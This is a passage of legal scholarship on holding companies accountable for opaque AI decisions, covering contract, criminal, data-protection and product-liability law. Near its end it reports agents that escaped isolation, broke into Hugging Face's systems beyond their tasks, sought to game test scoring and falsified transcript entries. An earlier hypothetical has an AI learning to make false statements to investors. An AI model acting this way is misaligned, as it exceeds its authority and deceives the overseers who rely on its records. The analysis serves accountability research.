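In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered whose knowledge counts. B2C2 used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. The programmer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, in case the program could not get enough market data. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off the data. Quoine's software then bought ether from B2C2 on behalf of other customers at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

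Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake about the price and B2C2 had known it. But no person at B2C2 had agreed to the trades when they happened. The majority reasoned that the program was deterministic and could only do what its programmer had told it to do, so they examined the programmer's state of mind. They asked whether he had set the price believing that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and whether he had meant to exploit that. They found that he had not, and B2C2 won on the contract claim. Jonathan Mance, the one judge who dissented, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

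The majority's approach works because a person chose the number 10 and could explain why. If B2C2 had used a trained neural network, nobody would have chosen the price, and the programmer could explain only how the training worked. A court could still ask what goal the developers set, what they saw in tests and what they did when strange prices appeared. Because these questions are about people, they can be answered even if the weights are opaque. But the answers may show only that the developers knew their program could make odd offers, not that they knew this offer would exploit a mistake. Mance's test is easier to apply to a trained system because it does not require anyone to have had the price in mind.

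The Law Commission describes a similar problem in criminal law. In its example, a company lets an AI system write to investors, and the system learns that false statements attract more money. No employee reads the messages, so the company does not know about the statements. In the United Kingdom, it is an offence to make a false statement knowingly or recklessly to persuade someone to invest, but only people's knowledge counts. To prove recklessness, the prosecution would have to show that the company was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably. The Law Commission thinks this could be difficult, so perhaps nobody would be guilty.

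Bathaee's pessimism is more convincing about intent than about negligence. He imagines a dominant software company that uses an AI to remove slow features from its product. The AI removes one that a competitor depends on. Examining the AI cannot prove that the company wanted this, so the proof would have to come from something like an email or an instruction. A company could even benefit from not checking how its system behaves, since each report it reads is evidence of what it knew.

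### Decisions that people can foresee

The rule of law requires a different kind of foreseeability, by the person a decision affects. The European Court of Human Rights set out the standard in *Sunday Times v United Kingdom* (1979). English courts had banned a newspaper article about thalidomide, a drug that had caused severe birth defects, while lawsuits over the drug were pending. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may restrict free speech only in ways "prescribed by law". The court held that a rule counts as law only if people can foresee the consequences of their actions "to a degree that is reasonable in the circumstances", with legal advice if they need it. It did not require certainty, because that would make the law too rigid to adapt. The English rules met this standard, although the ban violated the Convention for another reason.

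The standard applies to states, so suppose a public office takes over the lender's model and its missed-payment policy. A lawyer who reads the policy would tell the applicant to expect a refusal, but the model would approve her 38% of the time. Without the missed payment, she would qualify under the policy, but the model would still refuse her 60% of the time. Although the policy is clear, it barely helps people predict what the office will do.

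If the office gave the lawyer access to the model, she could submit the form 1,000 times and estimate the chance of refusal to within about three percentage points. This is more precise than most legal advice, but her client couldn't learn from it how to act. Nor could anyone justify the remaining uncertainty as a result of keeping the rule flexible. When a statute contains a vague term such as "reasonable excuse", lawyers can study earlier decisions, and the uncertainty shrinks as courts give reasons in new cases, whereas a random draw remains just as uncertain however many decisions are made.

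Language models can give different answers to the same legal question. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) gave three leading models of the time the facts and both sides' arguments from 500 disputes in real cases. They repeatedly asked each model which side should win, with the temperature at zero. Claude 3.5 changed its answer on roughly a tenth of the questions, GPT-4o on more than two-fifths and Gemini 1.5 on about half.

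These shares are higher than the chance that two people would get different answers. A model that favours the same side 99% of the time will still give at least one different answer in 18% of sets of 20 repetitions. Disputes that reach a court are also closer than most, because people tend to settle the clear ones, and human judges disagree about them too. The models date from 2024, so the figures do not describe current ones. But the differences between the three models show that an office could change how predictable its decisions are by switching suppliers.

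Rane calls such variation inescapable, but Thinking Machines Lab eliminated it in its test by changing the software. An office could also run the model 101 times and take the majority answer. If the model has a 62% chance of refusing each time, the majority answer would be refusal in more than 99% of cases. Both methods make the answers consistent for identical applicants, but an applicant still can't work out the decision in advance from the published rules. For example, a model could consistently refuse people from the harbour district, and those people may have no idea why.

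Knowing which factors matter most to an AI in general is not enough to predict its decision in a particular case. Bathaee imagines a judge who uses an AI to recommend sentences. An expert might establish that the defendant's postcode is the third or fourth most important factor overall. But the same factor can decide one case and make no difference in the next, depending on the other factors, so a defendant who knows the ranking still can't predict his own sentence.

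An official who asks a model about such a case only once sees a confident answer for one side and cannot tell that a second attempt might have produced an equally confident answer for the other. Officials who use a model in these cases should therefore ask the same question several times and vary the wording. If the answer changes, the answers give them no good reason to prefer either side, and they have to decide the case themselves. If it stays the same, this shows only that the model is consistent, and they still need to check the answer against the law.

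## Whether anyone can be held accountable without an explanation

To hold the companies behind the models accountable, the refused loan applicant needs grounds for challenging the decision as wrong, and the heart patient's family, who want compensation, need proof that the system caused the death. European law has separate rules for these two situations, and neither set requires a complete account of how a model works.

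### A refused contract for €10 a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what a company must tell someone about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as unable to afford it.

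The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and claimed that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. An Austrian court ruled against the agency in 2019. The agency still told her nothing more, and the City of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling, so CK went back to court. She also had reason to doubt what the agency had told her, because the score it sent her indicated very good credit, yet the operator had turned her down for bad credit.

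An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should get her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also thought she should get a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

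The Court of Justice reasoned that people cannot properly use their GDPR right to contest an automated decision unless they understand the reasons for it. The company must therefore explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The court added that companies must give this explanation even when the operations are complex. It suggested that the Vienna court might accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result.

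If the same standard applied to the loan example, the lender could not satisfy it with the engineer's record of every multiplication or by saying that nobody understands the model. The word "actually" also means that an account of how a system is supposed to work is not enough. If CK's real assessment differed from the one the agency described to her, the agency has to explain the difference.

A company also cannot decide for itself that its trade secrets outweigh the right to an explanation. If it thinks the information would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it has to give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR rules out an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

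This arrangement suits language models fairly well. The loan applicant could do little with the model's weights, but an authority could ask an expert to rerun her application. The GDPR also lets authorities demand information from firms that process data on another company's behalf, which could include the lender's supplier. None of this helps if the supplier has deleted the version of the model used to refuse her the loan.

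### What the lender could tell the applicant

CK's case concerned a credit score. If a language model had made the decision, as in the loan example, the lender could offer several kinds of explanation.

The easiest explanation to produce is a rationale that the model writes itself. It would be short and readable, but these rationales often leave out factors that changed the answer, so the lender would have to test it first. A letter that gave the missed payment as the reason would fail the test, because the missed payment barely affected the score.

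A list of influential factors, based on such tests, would reveal the effect of the applicant's postcode and give her grounds for a challenge. But it would leave out the lender's prompt and the random draw, which are both part of the procedure. An instruction in the prompt, such as the one about the harbour district, is a principle the lender applied. An explanation that omitted the draw would also misdescribe how the lender reached its decision. Few lenders would want to tell an applicant that they used a random draw, which is a good reason not to use sampling for such decisions.

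A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed it for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They argued that it can help people understand a decision, contest it and learn what to change, without any knowledge of the system's inner workings. To find the smallest sufficient change, they solve

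$$\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x').$$

Here x is the person's real data, x′ is an altered version, f(x′) is the system's output for that version, and y′ is the output the person wanted. The squared term penalises versions that do not produce the wanted output, and d measures how far the altered version is from the real one. The search raises λ, which increases the penalty for missing the wanted output, until the system's output is close enough to it.

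In the loan example, 3,000 more in yearly income lowered the probability of "refuse" from 0.62 to 0.48. If each extra unit of income had the same effect on the scores, and the software always chose the highest score, about 2,600 more would have been enough for a loan. With sampling at temperature 1, no income guarantees a loan, and the applicant would need about 18,000 more to bring her chance of refusal down to 5%. Counterfactuals are therefore much clearer as advice when the system's decisions are repeatable.

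A lender could also abuse counterfactuals by truthfully telling the applicant about her income and never mentioning her postcode. She would learn how to get a loan next time but nothing that helped her contest this refusal. The formula does not prevent this, because a different postcode and a higher income have no natural common scale, and whoever defines d influences which change counts as smallest. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several different counterfactuals, which would make such omissions harder to hide.

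A circuit, the traced path of features from the application form to "refuse", comes closest to showing what the model did. The full graph would fail the Court of Justice's requirement that an explanation be concise, but a one-sentence summary might pass. However, a lender that rents its model cannot trace circuits, and researchers who can get satisfying results for only a minority of prompts. For now, circuits would be more useful to an authority checking a short explanation than to the applicant.

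The court was willing to accept an account of how different data would have changed the result, which suggests that an explanation of what was "actually applied" need not describe the model's inner mechanism. A stricter reading, under which only the inner mechanism would count, is possible, but then nobody could lawfully leave such a decision to a language model, since complexity is no excuse. Under the less demanding reading, the lender could probably comply by telling the applicant which data and instructions it used, which factors mattered most in tests, what would have led to approval and what part chance played. These statements all describe the system's behaviour, so an authority could check them by rerunning the application, provided that the lender chose to keep the necessary records.

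### When an employee makes the final decision

The right that CK relied on covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that a score itself counts as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Companies therefore can't avoid the rule by having an employee approve every score. But if the employee really weighs the model's output against other evidence, the rule may not apply.

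Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risks, also covers decisions in which a person takes part. It applies to listed high-risk systems, including those used to assess people's creditworthiness. If a decision based on such a system's output significantly affects someone, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can require the deployer to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

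The duty covers more decisions than the GDPR but may require less detail about the model. A lender might satisfy it by writing that an employee read the application and the model's recommendation, then refused the loan because of the missed payment. But if the employee follows the recommendation 99 times in 100, the lender could describe the model's role honestly only by saying that its recommendation usually determines the outcome. The lender would then have to find out which factors had influenced that recommendation.

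It is not entirely clear when people can start to use Article 86. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and *Digital Omnibus AI* (SRD Rechtsanwälte, 2026) confirms that the Omnibus, a law amending the Act, left that date unchanged. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) explains that the Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on its face it already applies. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a lender could plausibly argue that until those rules apply, no system is legally high-risk and nobody can invoke Article 86. Until a court rules on that argument, the GDPR gives a refused applicant the safer claim.

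### Air Canada's chatbot

When someone claims compensation, a court may not need an explanation of the system. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket being issued. Moffatt bought two flights at full price and applied, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

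In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called the argument "remarkable" and replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

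Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so Rivers did not know whether the chatbot ran on a language model, and he did not need to know. Moffatt had to show that the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had been careless about its accuracy, and that he had lost money by reasonably relying on it. Most of the proof came from a screenshot, the airline's own policy page and the ticket prices.

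The decision is a weak precedent. In a 2024 mailing-list message titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Steve Hedley called it "low-level" and its analysis superficial. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, but he did not discuss what tests or safeguards a careful airline would have used. In a serious injury case, the company would present evidence of its testing, and the two sides would argue about it at length. Moffatt's case was also easy because the chatbot's answer was clearly wrong under the airline's policy, whereas experts may disagree about how a hospital's agent should rank patients.

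Rivers also drew an inference from missing evidence. Moffatt claimed the reduced fare would have been about 380 dollars each way. The airline was in the best position to prove a different figure but did not try, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's. The European Union's new rules on defective products include a similar principle.

### Proving a defect that nobody can explain

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by their defective products, even if the manufacturers were not careless. A claimant therefore does not have to prove that the harm was foreseeable, as in negligence. The Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the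 Directive's explanatory recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes.

Suppose that the heart patient died in a European hospital and his family sues the developer of the scheduling agent. The family has to prove that the agent was defective, that it suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. Without help, it could fail on the defect or its effect because nobody can explain why the agent moved him down the list. Articles 9 and 10 make the proof easier:

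1. The family presents enough facts and evidence to make its claim plausible, such as hospital records showing that the patient was urgent and that the agent postponed him. The court then orders the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The court can protect trade secrets and can require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form.
2. If the developer does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the agent was defective. It presumes the same if the family shows that the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. The Directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes.
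3. Once the family has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect.
4. The developer may disclose everything and still leave the family with excessive difficulties, especially because of technical or scientific complexity. In that case the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the family shows that what it wants the court to presume is likely.
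5. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence of its own.

According to a recital that applies the fourth step to AI systems, the family has to argue that it faces excessive difficulties but does not have to prove them. It also does not have to explain the agent's specific characteristics or how they make the causal link harder to establish. The recital's examples of complexity include machine learning and cases in which a claimant would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

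The family still has to show a likelihood, and it can do so from the agent's behaviour. Suppose its expert reruns that day's schedule 100 times, and the agent puts the patient below less urgent patients in 30 of those runs. This is good evidence of a defect, and the expert can obtain it without interpreting the model's weights. The family also has to show that the delay probably killed him, which requires evidence from a cardiologist more than from an expert on language models.

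The presumption helps more in some countries than in others. According to the recital, national law often requires a high degree of probability. If the evidence makes a defect 60% likely, the family would lose under that standard but could win with the presumption. Irish civil courts ordinarily require only that something be more likely than not, so 60% would already be enough and the presumption may add little.

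The developer has another defence if it can prove that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Opacity alone should not establish this defence, because testing can reveal that an agent postpones urgent patients even if nobody can explain why. The Directive also counts knowledge gained while the product remains under the manufacturer's control, including while the manufacturer can still supply updates. A developer that keeps updating its agent therefore can't rely only on what people knew at launch.

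Countries can drop this defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, reports that Finland will continue to exclude it while Germany largely keeps it. When the survey was done in late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had written the Directive into national law. Twelve other countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known progress. All 27 have to finish by 9 December 2026. The rules cover products that go on the market after 8 December 2026, a day earlier than the original text said before it was corrected. Older products stay under the old rules, but a product that gets a substantial software update counts as new from the day of the update.

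The Directive does not help the refused loan applicant, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, which might have helped her. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and sometimes presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. She would therefore have to rely on national law and the GDPR.

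### What records can establish about agents

Disclosure helps a claimant only if the defendant has useful records. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three researchers working for METR investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned from about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

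The researchers found from the records that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The researchers could reconstruct the order of events and show that one agent had assigned work to many others. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. The attack seemed to be aimed more at learning how the test was scored than at stealing the answers. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, which led them to look for ways to cheat.

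The researchers reached these findings without interpreting any weights. Schliesser's complaint that language models have no equivalent of a flight recorder is therefore only partly right for agents that work in text. A chain of thought can leave out what influenced an agent, so it is uncertain evidence of motive. The messages between agents are better evidence, because they were part of the conduct. If one agent asks another to do something and the other does it, the request helps explain the action, whatever either wrote in private.

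The records were incomplete, and the agents had tampered with some of them. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. All the examples the researchers found were small and easy to spot, but they could not rule out others. There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing.

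Wijk and colleagues could say a good deal about what the agents did but much less about whether OpenAI had been careless. This was because of the investigation's limited scope, not the models' opacity. Under the terms agreed with OpenAI, they did not examine the company's safeguards, its planned remedies or how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but the researchers state that no removal affected their conclusions except where they note it. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticises OpenAI for setting restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation, and wants legislators to consider compulsory investigations of serious incidents. A court deciding on negligence would need answers to the questions this inquiry left out, and it could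 order OpenAI to produce evidence about them.

### Compensation and recurrence

Critics of liability without explanation object that it compensates victims but does not stop the harm from happening again. Air Canada paid Moffatt and told him it had noted the misleading answer so it could update the chatbot. But the tribunal never learned why the chatbot gave that answer, and correcting one sentence does not stop a chatbot from inventing another policy. Similarly, if nobody knows what in their training led the agents to join the attack, OpenAI cannot be sure that retraining will remove the tendency.

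Still, a company can often prevent a repeat without finding the cause inside the model. An airline can restrict its chatbot to quoting the policy page. A hospital can have a nurse check every postponed heart operation, and a developer can remove impossible tasks from its tests and isolate its agents better. These measures are less reliable when the company replaces the model, because the new one may fail in ways nobody guarded against.

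Liability is supposed to give companies a reason to take such measures, but it works poorly when few victims claim. Suppose a chatbot misleads 1,000 customers, who lose 650 dollars each, and one in 50 sues. The customers lose 650,000 dollars, but the company pays only 13,000. A 50,000-dollar correction would be well worth making, yet the company saves money by not making it. The incentive is much stronger for deaths and serious injuries, where families are more likely to sue and the sums are larger.

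Liability can also discourage companies from investigating their own systems, and the new product rules only partly counter this. A court can presume a defect if a developer withholds evidence, but the duty to disclose covers only evidence that the developer has. A court can also presume a defect if a product lacks a legally required means of keeping logs. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have one, but the Omnibus postponed this requirement. For most of the listed uses, the new product rules will apply for nearly a year before the logging requirement does.

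Aviation separates the search for causes from the question of who pays. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, and nobody may use its conclusions about the cause as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Airlines and pilots also report near misses, so investigators can learn from them before anyone is hurt. METR wants something similar for AI. The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that METR has asked companies to log incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. The investigators would ask what motives drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced those motives.

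Voluntary inquiries are limited by their dependence on companies inviting outsiders in. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew their report might deter such invitations in future, and that this influenced some of their judgments about the drafting, although they stand by their conclusions. Investigators with legal powers would not need an invitation. Given the limits of current methods, even they might not find the cause inside the model, but they could rerun the system with one condition changed at a time to find out when the behaviour recurs. Knowing this would often be enough to prevent it. Wijk and colleagues could not run such tests on the main model in the Hugging Face incident because OpenAI had deactivated it and closed it to researchers.
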